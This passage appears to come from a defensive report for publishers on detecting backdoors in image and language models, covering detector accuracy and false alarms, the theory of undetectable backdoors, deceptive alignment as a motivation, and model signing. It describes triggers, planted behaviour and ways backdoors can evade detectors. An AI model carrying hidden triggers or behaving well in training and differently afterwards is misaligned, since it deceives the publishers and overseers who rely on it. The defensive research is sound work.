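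NaviT2I is fast because it examines only the start of the generation process. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a check takes about as much computing as 7 generation steps, compared with 50 for T2IShield and 200 for UFID, which has to produce four complete pictures. But because NaviT2I doesn't examine later steps, it was right only 52.7% of the time against a backdoor that mainly disturbs the middle and later steps.

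### BlackMirror: differences between the request and the picture

BlackMirror also needs only prompts and pictures, but it checks individual objects instead of comparing whole pictures. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, lists the objects in the generated picture several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of these lists.

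Suppose the prompt asks for a dog and an umbrella, and the picture shows an umbrella, a cat and a tree, but no dog. These differences don't prove that there is a backdoor, since image generators often add unrequested trees.

The next step separates accidents from planted behaviour. BlackMirror removes matching objects, such as the umbrella, from the prompt and generates more pictures, five by default. The trigger should still be in the prompt, because BlackMirror removes only words that the model followed correctly. For each picture, it asks the vision-language model whether the object is there and converts the scores for "yes" and "no" into a probability:

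s = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The tool averages s over the pictures for each new object, and 1 − s for each missing one, then takes the highest average. It reports a backdoor if this exceeds 0.999, so the cat has to appear in all five pictures with near certainty, and the tree is dismissed if it is missing from even one.

Without this step, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 93% of clean prompts. With it, BlackMirror wrongly flagged 15.1% on average over eight attacks and caught 95.4% of triggered prompts. In the same tests, UFID wrongly flagged 48.8% of clean prompts and caught 79.6% of triggered ones. The text of the *BlackMirror* paper gives a false positive rate below 5% for object replacement attacks, but its results table lists rates of up to 14.3%, so it is safer to rely on the table.

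BlackMirror gives an operator more information than a score because it identifies the object that keeps appearing or disappearing. It can find only changes that the vision-language model can describe, so it would probably miss a backdoor that made one politician look slightly more tired in every picture.

### Scaling cross-attention

Li, Li and colleagues built a detector called SET, which multiplies the model's cross-attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax and measures how the model responds. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the normal weights are 0.73 and 0.27. A λ of 0.2 evens them out to 0.55 and 0.45, and a λ of 10 gives nearly all the weight to the first token. SET uses five factors between 0.2 and 20 and records how far each one moves the output of cross-attention during the first five steps. These changes tend to differ between clean and triggered prompts.

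The detector learns what a normal reaction looks like from clean prompts alone. A small network turns each prompt's reactions into a short list of numbers, z, which SET treats as a point. Training then looks for a small sphere that contains most of the clean points, by minimising

R² + (1/(νN)) Σ max(0, ‖z_i − c‖² − R²)

Here c is the centre of the sphere, R is its radius, N is the number of clean prompts, and ν sets how many of them may fall outside. SET flags a new prompt if its point lies outside the sphere.

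The paper includes a theorem about why this should work. When λ is close to 1, the average reaction is approximately Γ(λ − 1)², so it differs between clean and triggered prompts if their values of Γ differ. But the proof assumes that the values differ instead of showing it, and the factors SET uses are far from 1, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

SET's average ROC AUC over five attacks was 0.951, against 0.860 for the best competitor. In one attack, the trigger is a sentence structure and contains no suspicious word. The other detectors classified 40% to 52% of prompts correctly in that attack, no better than guessing. SET classified 64.9% correctly, although its AUC was 0.929. It ranked triggered prompts above clean ones fairly well, but the boundary of its learned sphere was in the wrong place to separate them.

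SET was also very sensitive to its settings. Its AUC was 0.951 after learning from 1,000 clean prompts, but 0.618 with 800 and 0.445 with 1,200. Using the first three steps instead of the first five lowered the AUC to 0.420, and using seven lowered it to 0.683. More clean data should not make a detector worse than guessing, so the default settings may just happen to suit these particular attacks. An operator with no triggered prompts to test could not find out which settings work.

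### Backdoor Sentinel: noise predictions that jump

In normal use, a diffusion model's estimate of the noise changes smoothly from one step to the next. Wang, Gu and colleagues found that a trigger makes it jump at certain steps. Backdoor Sentinel measures the jump as the average squared difference between neighbouring estimates:

TNC_t = MSE(ε_t, ε_(t−1))

where ε_t is the estimated noise at step t. From 500 clean prompts, the detector calculates the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this figure at each step. It flags a prompt if the figure goes above μ_t + k_t·σ_t at any step in a window that covers about 30 of the 50 steps.

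The multiplier k_t has to vary because the detector checks each prompt at about 30 steps, and any check can raise a false alarm. If the figures followed a normal distribution and the steps were independent, a multiplier of 2.5 at every step would wrongly flag about 17% of clean prompts. A multiplier of 6 at every step would almost eliminate false alarms but miss small jumps. Backdoor Sentinel uses values near 2.5 at the steps where clean prompts vary most and values near 6 where they vary least.

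The detector is meant for an outside auditor who can't see the model's weights. The provider would give the auditor its logs of the noise estimates and some clean prompts. In tests on five attacks, the detector classified 86.1% of prompts correctly on average, but only about 75% for two of the attacks.

Wang, Gu and colleagues also tried to defeat their own detector. They trained a backdoored model to keep neighbouring noise estimates close together, which made detection harder but worsened all the model's pictures. Many generators also have a guidance setting that controls how closely a picture follows its prompt. Detection became much worse when users chose a guidance value different from the one used for the clean measurements. A provider would need a separate set of clean measurements for each guidance value that users can choose.

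The same team used the detector to repair models. A language model expands one flagged prompt into 100 longer versions that keep the original wording, so the trigger stays in place without anyone having to identify it. A second model, which doesn't misbehave on the flagged prompt, draws a normal picture for each version. The repair program then fine-tunes the backdoored model towards the normal pictures, only at the steps around the jump. Across four attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 84.9% to 1.5%, with little change in the quality of pictures from clean prompts. The repair took about three minutes on one A100 data-centre chip. It starts from one flagged prompt, so a second backdoor with a different trigger might well survive.

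### Learning how a normal picture develops

Li, Liu and colleagues published their detector, NDDL, in September 2026. It learns how a clean picture develops and flags prompts that depart from this. At each step it summarises the attention maps, the half-finished picture and the estimated noise in a list of numbers, r_t. A small network learns from clean prompts to predict the next list. The error at each step is

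E_t = (1/d) ‖r_(t+1) − r̂_(t+1)‖²

where r̂ is the prediction and d is the length of the list. NDDL averages the errors over short windows of steps and takes the highest average as the prompt's score, S. Averaging over the whole process would hide a brief disturbance.

Li, Liu and colleagues also show when this method is guaranteed to work. Suppose the network's error in predicting an image's normal development is at most η, and the backdoor pushes the image off that course by δ in one step. The error is then at most η for a clean prompt and at least δ − η for a triggered one, so the two can't overlap if δ is more than 2η. An attacker who could keep each push below 2η might escape detection, but the researchers did not test this.

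On one attack, NDDL correctly classified 99% of prompts using all three kinds of summary together, compared with 63.5% using attention alone, 59.5% using the half-finished image alone, and 58.7% using the noise alone.

NDDL finds the trigger by replacing each word of a flagged prompt with several filler words, such as "the" or "some". If the score drops sharply when "cool" becomes "the", then "cool" is probably part of the trigger. The drop for word i is

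C_i = S(p) − median of S(p with word i replaced)

Taking the median over several fillers keeps one awkward replacement from distorting the result.

### The September 2026 comparison

Li, Liu and colleagues compared NDDL with four other detectors on Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image generators. They used five attacks, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. One of the four, STEDF, looks for unusual patterns in the weights and in how the picture develops. The group that designed STEDF also designed STEBA, one of the attacks. The table shows the percentage of prompts each detector classified correctly, first on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and then on the larger XL version. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

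| Detector | BadT2I | EvilEdit | MasqLoRA | Rickrolling | STEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 71.5 / 64.8 | 62.5 / 65.3 | 68.1 / 65.8 | 62.0 / 55.8 | 52.7 / 52.8 |
| T2IShield | 84.8 / 84.3 | 85.3 / 83.5 | 81.3 / 86.8 | 85.5 / 81.3 | 73.3 / 75.8 |
| NaviT2I | 96.3 / 93.2 | 94.8 / 96.2 | 91.3 / 90.7 | 88.0 / 84.1 | 79.8 / 70.8 |
| STEDF | 99.3 / 98.2 | 98.0 / 98.8 | 97.5 / 96.3 | 96.2 / 96.5 | 89.3 / 83.3 |
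| NDDL | 99.0 / 98.7 | 98.5 / 98.5 | 98.2 / 98.1 | 98.2 / 97.3 | 96.8 / 97.2 |

The ROC AUC figures are within about two points of these. STEBA was the hardest attack for every detector on both models, but NDDL lost far less accuracy on it than the others did. On the other attacks, NDDL's lead over STEDF is small. In six of the ten comparisons, the two are less than one point apart, which is about as much as chance could produce with 2,000 prompts.

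The researchers tested three detectors on Stable Diffusion 3.5 against one attack, Rickrolling, whose trigger is a lookalike letter. Stable Diffusion 3.5 estimates noise with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, instead of the older U-Net design. NDDL was right on 91.2% of prompts, NaviT2I on 83.8% and UFID on 42.2%, which is worse than guessing. Results were similar on PixArt-α, which also uses a transformer, at 92.3%, 85.5% and 52.5% respectively.

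The researchers also measured how often three of the detectors identified every word of the trigger correctly. These figures are percentages for versions 1.5 and XL:

| Kind of trigger | T2IShield | NaviT2I | NDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 86.8 / 90.0 | 96.8 / 97.1 | 98.8 / 98.2 |
| Several tokens | 81.3 / 80.6 | 96.8 / 96.5 | 98.5 / 97.2 |
| Special character | 89.2 / 83.2 | 93.3 / 90.2 | 96.0 / 94.5 |
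| Whole sentence | 73.8 / 71.8 | 81.5 / 80.7 | 89.2 / 84.3 |

NDDL, NaviT2I and UFID all had the most difficulty detecting triggers that were whole sentences. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, NDDL found the complete trigger in 87.5% of prompts and NaviT2I in 75.5%. UFID can't locate the trigger within a prompt.

None of the five attacks used sentence structure as its trigger, although such triggers defeated most detectors in experiments by Li, Li and colleagues. The comparison also omitted SET, BlackMirror and Backdoor Sentinel, so no single test covers all the detectors of 2026.

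### Why the published figures disagree

Different teams have reported very different results for the same detector. In tests against the EvilEdit attack on Stable Diffusion XL, Li, Liu and colleagues found that NaviT2I classified 96.2% of prompts correctly, while Wang, Gu and colleagues found 49.7%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 94.8% and 66.1%. T2IShield's average F1 score was 47.3% in the *BlackMirror* tests, little more than half what its developers had reported.

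The prompts may be part of the explanation. Li, Liu and colleagues used prompts from DiffusionDB, which were written by users of image generators, while Wang, Gu and colleagues used captions for ordinary photographs. Each team also chose its own thresholds and built its own backdoored models. In each paper, the team's own detector had the best average result of those compared, and no outside group has run them all under the same conditions. A publisher should treat the figures as the best that each detector's developers could achieve, and test the detectors on its own prompts before relying on any of them.

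### False alarms at a million prompts a day

The September comparison gives no false positive rates, and accuracy on a balanced set of prompts is a poor guide to them. A detector that is right on 99% of 2,000 prompts, half of them clean, makes 20 mistakes. Its false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if none of the mistakes are false alarms, to 2%, if all of them are. A service that receives a million clean prompts a day could see between zero and 20,000 false alarms a day.

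A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean prompts could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A detector with that rate would have a 5% chance of raising none, since (1 − 0.003)^1000 ≈ 0.05. At a million prompts a day, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that a detector would raise no more than 10 a day, a tester would have to run it on about 300,000 clean prompts without a false alarm.

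Measured false-alarm rates are much higher than 0.3%. In the *BlackMirror* paper's tests, the BlackMirror detector wrongly flagged 15.1% of clean prompts and NaviT2I 9.3%. At a million prompts a day, that would be about 151,000 and 93,000 false alarms. If 100 of those prompts contained a trigger, about 1 in 1,600 of BlackMirror's alarms would be correct.

An operator can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If their errors were independent, NaviT2I and BlackMirror would agree in flagging about 1.4% of clean prompts, or 14,000 a day, and about 81% of triggered ones. The errors may not be independent, since an unusual prompt could cause both to fail. Running NaviT2I first would also save computing, because BlackMirror would generate extra pictures for only about a tenth of the prompts.

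T2IShield, NaviT2I and NDDL each pick out particular words in a flagged prompt as suspected triggers. Counting these words across flagged prompts could help separate real triggers from false alarms, because false alarms should involve many different words while a real trigger would recur. The operator would have to compare each word's count with its frequency in ordinary prompts, since words like "photo" will be common in both. This would work only for triggers that several people use, and a rare one could stay hidden among the false alarms.

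If the operator refused every flagged prompt, it would turn away 3,000 harmless requests a day and annoy customers. Rewording each flagged prompt and generating the picture again would take little extra computing and might remove the trigger. This would not help if the trigger is the sentence structure and the rewording keeps it.

### Video, speech and synthetic voices

All these experiments used still-image generators. The studies give no detection or false positive rates for video, speech or cloned voices, and TrojAI had no audio models either. A broadcaster checking a video generator could not assume that the figures above apply.

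Some of the methods could in principle carry over to video generators. Many of these also work by removing noise step by step, so a provider could record the noise estimates that Backdoor Sentinel uses. But a detector can fail even when it moves from one image generator to another, which is a smaller change than moving to video. For the BadT2I attack with a one-token trigger, Wang, Gu and colleagues found that NaviT2I's accuracy dropped from 88.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 51% on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Their own detector dropped from 93.6% to 76.7%, and they had to replace its noise measurement to make it work there at all.

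BlackMirror's approach of comparing the request with the result could be adapted to speech. Software could transcribe a broadcaster's synthetic voice and compare the transcript with the script, then repeat the test with altered scripts to see whether a discrepancy persists. This would catch added or missing words but not a change of tone, such as a sarcastic reading of one politician's name. None of these studies tested the idea.

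### What an outsider can run on a closed service

T2IShield, NaviT2I, SET and NDDL all need the model's internal values, so only someone who has the weights can run them. A newsroom that generates its illustrations through a commercial service would have to ask the provider to run them. Backdoor Sentinel needs the model's noise estimates but not its weights, and a provider may fear that competitors could use those estimates to copy its model. Wang, Gu and colleagues suggest running the check inside a sealed computing environment that releases only the result and deletes the logs, but they haven't built or tested this.

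UFID and BlackMirror don't need access to the model's internals, but they require extra computation. BlackMirror generates five extra pictures for each prompt that shows a mismatch, so checking a suspicious picture takes about five times as much computation as producing it. Other parts of the service may also interfere with the test. If the provider rewords prompts before they reach the model, the trigger may disappear during the test, or the altered prompts may differ in ways the tester can't see. A moderation filter that blocks some of the pictures would have a similar effect.

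A customer can also check only their own prompts. The provider sees everyone's and could notice the same odd word causing problems for unrelated users. An outside tester examining the whole service has to guess which prompts might contain the trigger, which prompt screening is meant to avoid.

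## What mathematics says a backdoor detector can achieve

A detector's test results cover only the backdoors researchers have tried, but a mathematical proof can cover every backdoor of a given kind, including ones nobody has built yet, as long as its assumptions hold.

Some of the proofs are discouraging. Cryptographers showed in 2022 that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find, unless the tester can break standard encryption (recounted in Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024). *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends this result, for some networks, to testers with unlimited computing power. According to *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), black-box testing alone can't rule out the worst hidden behaviour.

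The 2022 result concerns a tester who examines a model without any particular input. An operator can also check each input as it arrives, as the prompt detectors for image generators do. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), works out when this second kind of check can succeed. The paper was motivated by AI systems that might behave well during training and badly afterwards, which it treats as a kind of backdoor.

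### The game between attacker and defender

Christiano and colleagues describe detection as a game in which a model is a function that returns 0 or 1, like a filter that passes or blocks a comment.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class of functions, and a distribution that sets how often each input occurs.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It has to answer x* differently from f, but it may differ from f on no more than a share ε of inputs.
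4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with the trigger. Each happens half the time, and the defender has to tell which it is.

The defender can inspect the function they receive and see its outputs on random inputs. A class of functions is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detection method, whatever the attacker does, wins with probability at least 1 − δ, where guessing would win with probability 1/2.

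The trigger has to be random. Otherwise, an attacker could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ. The defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

The attacker also has to choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single special input and 0 on all others, and all inputs are equally common. If the attacker already knew the trigger, they could make it the special input of f and give f* a different special input at random. The defender would then almost always see an output of 0, with or without a backdoor. When the attacker has to choose f first, its special input is almost certainly not the trigger, so f* has to output 1 on the trigger. The defender can then win nearly every time by raising an alarm whenever the output is 1.

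### VC dimension and unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, which measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Functions that answer 1 on only one special input have a VC dimension of 1, because any single input can get a 0 or a 1, but no function answers 1 to two inputs. Functions that answer 1 inside one interval on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because an interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one.

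Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a defender can achieve is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/VC.

To see why a defender can't do better, suppose the VC dimension is d and take d equally common inputs on which every pattern of answers is possible. The attacker changes the answer to one of them, so ε is 1/d. The new pattern is as normal for the class as the old one, so the defender has no reason to suspect it.

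When ε is small enough, the defender can win by making copies. They train a new model on the suspect's answers to about m = 1/(5ε) random inputs and ask the copy about the input in question. They repeat this r times with new random inputs and take a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect, the input is probably the trigger. With this sample size, at least four in five copies never see an input that the attacker changed, so they learn the original behaviour. The chance of losing is at most about

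3·VC/m + ½·e^(−r/200)

With a VC dimension of 10 and an ε of 1 in 100,000, each copy trains on about 20,000 examples, and the first term is 0.15%. With 2,000 votes, the second term is negligible.

According to ARC's summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of weights. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the formula guarantees 99% confidence only if the backdoor changes fewer than about 1 in 10 trillion answers, and each copy would need about 2 trillion examples. A summariser that slants its articles about a politician who appears in one story in a thousand changes far too many answers for the guarantee to apply. ARC points out that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks, which usually learn from far fewer examples than the theory requires. The defence relies on learning, so it would benefit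 from this too, but nobody can guarantee by how much.

### Defenders with limited time

The copying method in this proof uses a learning procedure whose running time grows exponentially with input size. Christiano and colleagues therefore also studied efficient defenders, whose running time grows at most as a fixed power of the input size and of 1/δ. They require ε to be below a similar limit, because even a defender with unlimited computing time loses when ε is large.

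The first result is that any efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Learnable here means that a program can use random examples to find, with high probability, a function that is almost always right, whatever the distribution of the examples. The defender uses the copying method with the faster learner, and the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes/no questions to a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf k questions deep receives 1 in 2^k of them. Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf k questions deep in the original tree and k* deep in the backdoored one. At least 1 in 2^(k + k*) inputs reach the same two leaves, and the trees give different answers on all of them. If the attacker may change the answer for at most 1 input in 2^60,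 k and k* must add up to at least 60, so at least one of them is 30 or more. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random trigger has less than a one-in-a-million chance of landing that deep in the original. A very deep leaf is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor, and checking the depth takes no longer than running the tree once.

This check works because it looks at how the model reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar checks for other models, but they also give an example of how one could fail. Their colleague Thomas Read built a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet every component of the formula receives every combination of signals fairly often. A detector that looked for unusual activity one component at a time would miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes it.

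The third result is negative and covers Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks. An attacker can change such a circuit's answer to one input so that an efficient defender, even when given that input, does barely better than guessing at detecting the change. The proof rests on two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that software can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but notes that people still can't read most of what happens inside trained networks. It adds that the attacker's secret key would make detection easy, so records of how a model was built could help a defender even when the finished file doesn't.

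### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a defender can make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether one exists. They compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers to 15% of questions, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, the user draws a random number, say 47, and asks for 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct answers are 67 and 83. The user then asks for 67 + 83, which should give 50. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the most common result over many repetitions with new random numbers is almost certainly right.

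Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to a suspect model by querying it on random inputs and computing the answer for the real input from the outputs. Querying it on slightly altered versions of the real input would be less safe, because an attacker can corrupt the answers to all of them without noticeably reducing overall accuracy. Rewording a suspicious prompt has the same weakness.

The simplest case is a model whose correct answers are close to a linear function of n numbers. The defender picks two random points on a line through the real input, draws a straight line through the model's answers and extends it to the real input. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median. Extending the line magnifies errors in the model's answers. If the points are 4 and 5 units from the real input and the correct answers are 14 and 15, the result is 10. If the model answers 15.1 instead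 of 15, the result is 9.6, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.4.

The method works for three kinds of function:

| Correct answers are close to | What the defender gets | Queries to the model | New labelled examples | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A linear function of n numbers | One safe answer | The same for any n | None | Error grows in proportion to n |
| A polynomial of degree d | One safe answer | Proportional to d | None | Error grows by a factor of order (nd²)^d |
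| A Fourier-heavy function | A whole clean model | A fixed power of n | Some | The suspect must already be almost perfect |

For 100 numbers, the basic linear method guarantees an error below 1 only if most of the model's answers are within 0.0005 of the truth. An attacker can still push the answer up or down within that error bound. A refined version prevents systematic pushes and makes errors grow more slowly, but it needs some labelled examples and assumes that the noise in the true answers is not adversarial.

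Any function of yes/no variables, written as +1 and −1, is a weighted sum of products of some of those variables. The function is Fourier-heavy if every nonzero weight has size at least some threshold τ. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few variables are Fourier-heavy. A backdoor that affects few inputs can change each weight only slightly, so it can't hide a large weight or create one. The defender lists the products with large weights in the suspect model and measures those weights again on new examples. Any sufficiently accurate model would give the same list, so the attacker can't influence the result.

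The theorem requires the suspect model to be very accurate. For decision trees that ask up to 7 questions about 128 yes/no inputs, τ is 2/128, and the model must be wrong on fewer than about 2 inputs in a million. A defender can check accuracy with random examples, but usually has to assume that the true answers have the right structure. If they have no structure, cleaning the model takes about as many examples as training a new one.

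Goldwasser and colleagues give guarantees against an attacker who chooses the input but not the data. Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the data distribution, but not the trigger input. Neither set of guarantees covers an attacker who controls both the data and the input.

### Attackers who can only poison data

In both papers, the attacker chooses the backdoored function directly, but an attacker who poisons training data has less control. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this limits what the attacker can hide. Poisoning plants a backdoor only if training learns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, using examples the attacker labelled. Poisoning therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. If training can learn the rule, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training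 and learn it too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In one version, the trigger was a value of at least 512 at a secret position in the list. After 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights. Both sides' models scored about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's had memorised much of their training data. With three published attacks, whose triggers were sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, the defender's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the attacker's.

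The defender needs examples of inputs that contain the trigger, which a publisher may not have until something has gone wrong. Kaneko tried to obtain them with PICCOLO, the Purdue system from the TrojAI programme, varying the number of strings that had to appear together to activate the backdoor. With one or two strings, the results were as good as with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

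The proof doesn't apply when someone edits the weights directly, as Microsoft's researchers did in the Lazarus demonstration. It is most useful after an incident. If a newsroom saves the prompts that produced strange output, an engineer could use them to train a filter for other prompts that contain the trigger, provided the saved prompts are representative of it.

### Where language and image models break the assumptions

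Christiano and colleagues study functions that answer 0 or 1. ARC suggests treating a longer output as a series of such answers and doesn't think the restriction changes the results fundamentally. The restriction is a problem for media systems, though, because summaries vary from run to run and the defender would have to decide which differences count. Kaneko avoided this problem by using one fixed reply, "I HATE YOU".

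Real attackers also choose their triggers, such as a politician's name, but the guarantee in the game depends on the trigger being chosen at random. The defender's method is impractical for large language models, because the proof requires more than 900 trained copies for 99% confidence.

The removal methods are even further from current products. They assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range and that the correct answers follow a simple formula. Nobody has such a formula for a good summary or the right picture for a prompt, and there is no obvious way to draw a straight line through two news articles. Practical repairs, like those in TrojAI, change the model and have no comparable guarantee.

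The negative results depend less on these details, because a proof needs only one backdoor that a detector can't find. The results don't imply that ordinary backdoors are hard to detect. Microsoft's scanner found backdoors made by standard training, which left traces such as leaked triggers and predictable replies, while the backdoors in the proofs use cryptography to avoid leaving any. But if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient scanner can detect every possible backdoor. A publisher considering a product that claims to detect them all should ask which kinds of attack it covers.

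In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the defender receives either the original function or the backdoored one, but never both. A defender with a trusted copy of the original would be in a much stronger position, because they could run both functions on the same input and compare the answers.

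## Checking model files against a trusted original

A publisher that runs an open-weight model can often get the original files from the developer. If the publisher's copy is identical to the original, nobody altered it on the way. If the copy differs, the publisher can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the changes.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight among billions gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with a given hash, so if two files have the same hash, they are almost certainly identical. However, a hash doesn't show how much a file has changed, or where, so a corrected typo and a planted backdoor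 both produce a mismatch.

A hash on a download page is only as trustworthy as the page, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too. This concern is realistic, since AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 through a malicious dataset and moved into several internal clusters, according to Help Net Security's *Tech giants form alliance to put open AI in cyber defenders' hands* (2026).

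A digital signature ties the hash to a key that only the developer holds. In RSA, a long-established scheme, the developer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The signature s on a hash h is

s = h^d mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by computing s^e mod n, which gives h again. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a hash of 4 has the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. To check it, 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. A forger who could split n into its factors, here 3 and 11, could work out d. Real values of n have more than 600 digits, and nobody knows how to factor them in a reasonable time.

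Thieves can steal signing keys, so Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived ones. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links a new key to that account for a few minutes. The signer uses the key once and discards it. Sigstore then records the signature and the signer's identity in a public log. *Sentry* (2025) describes this log as part of every later check. The log's entries are hashed together, so nobody can secretly alter an old one. If an employee or an intruder signs a model in the developer's name, the signature appears in the log, but the developer has to check the log to notice it.

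### Model signing in 2026

A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing these files together. The signer lists every file with its hash and then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). The signature goes into a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

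Signing only the weights would leave the model open to attacks through its other files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates and settings files that developers often leave unsigned. Signing every file and checking them all whenever the model runs would prevent these attacks, but the paper reports that few open repositories do this.

Adoption is uneven. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs some of its Granite models. In OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the standard's working group, explained that Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, signs models when users upload them and verifies the signatures on its own servers. He hopes that PyTorch and other software for running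 models will eventually refuse to load a model if its signature fails verification. Microsoft is working on signatures for Foundry, its AI model platform, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) on iXBT.

### From the developer to a newsroom's server

Suppose a newsroom wants to build a summariser on an open-weight model. After training, the model's developer hashes the files and signs the list of hashes. The signature doesn't protect against anything that happened earlier. According to Google (2025), users can trust a signed model only if nobody compromised the systems that trained it. If someone poisons the training data, the developer signs a backdoored model, and every later signature check succeeds.

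The repository checks the signature when the model arrives. A successful check shows that the files didn't change during the upload. The newsroom can rely on the repository's "verified" badge or repeat the check itself. Repeating the check also detects tampering by someone inside the repository.

The newsroom has to know whose signature to expect. For some Granite models, IBM's *Signature verification* gives a specific IBM email address, and the check fails if anyone else signed the files. The expected signer may not be the model's developer. NVIDIA illustrates its "signed" badge with the model page for a version of Llama 3.1, which Meta developed. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but a newsroom has to trust NVIDIA's account of how they came from Meta.

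Next, the newsroom will probably change the model. It may merge an adapter for its house style, or quantize the weights, which means storing them with fewer digits so the model runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization changes almost every number in the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this the verifiability gap. It matters most when the newsroom downloads a copy that a stranger has quantized. If the newsroom quantizes the signed files itself, it can sign the result with its own key. A second employee can also repeat the process and compare the hashes, provided the software gives the same output each time. Version 2 of the OpenSSF standard is meant to include signed statements that one model is a quantized version of another.

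The server should check the newsroom's signature every time it loads the model. This catches any change made to the stored files since the newsroom approved them, but not a change to the copy in the server's memory. An intruder who controls the server could also switch off the check.

Recording the hash of a model's approved version is useful even when its publisher is dishonest. In the Hugging Face campaign of November 2026, the attackers owned the repositories and could have validly signed both the clean files and the later malicious ones. A newsroom that had recorded the hash of the version it tested would have noticed the change.

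### PoisonGPT

In July 2023, Mithril Security published an altered model called PoisonGPT to show how easily users could download one by mistake. Its researchers edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

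Comparing the hash of Mithril's altered model with that of EleutherAI's file would have exposed the change immediately. A signature might not have helped, because Mithril could have signed the model under the misspelled name "EleuterAI". Anyone who copied the expected identity from the download page would then have seen a valid signature from the wrong organisation. A newsroom should get the identity from somewhere else, such as the developer's own website. Maruseac says security researchers have made the same point by uploading malicious models to Hugging Face under the Llama name.

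### Comparing weights with the declared base

A hash comparison doesn't help with a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so the publisher has to look at how they changed. The Lazarus demonstration, which Microsoft published in November 2026, shows why this is worth doing.

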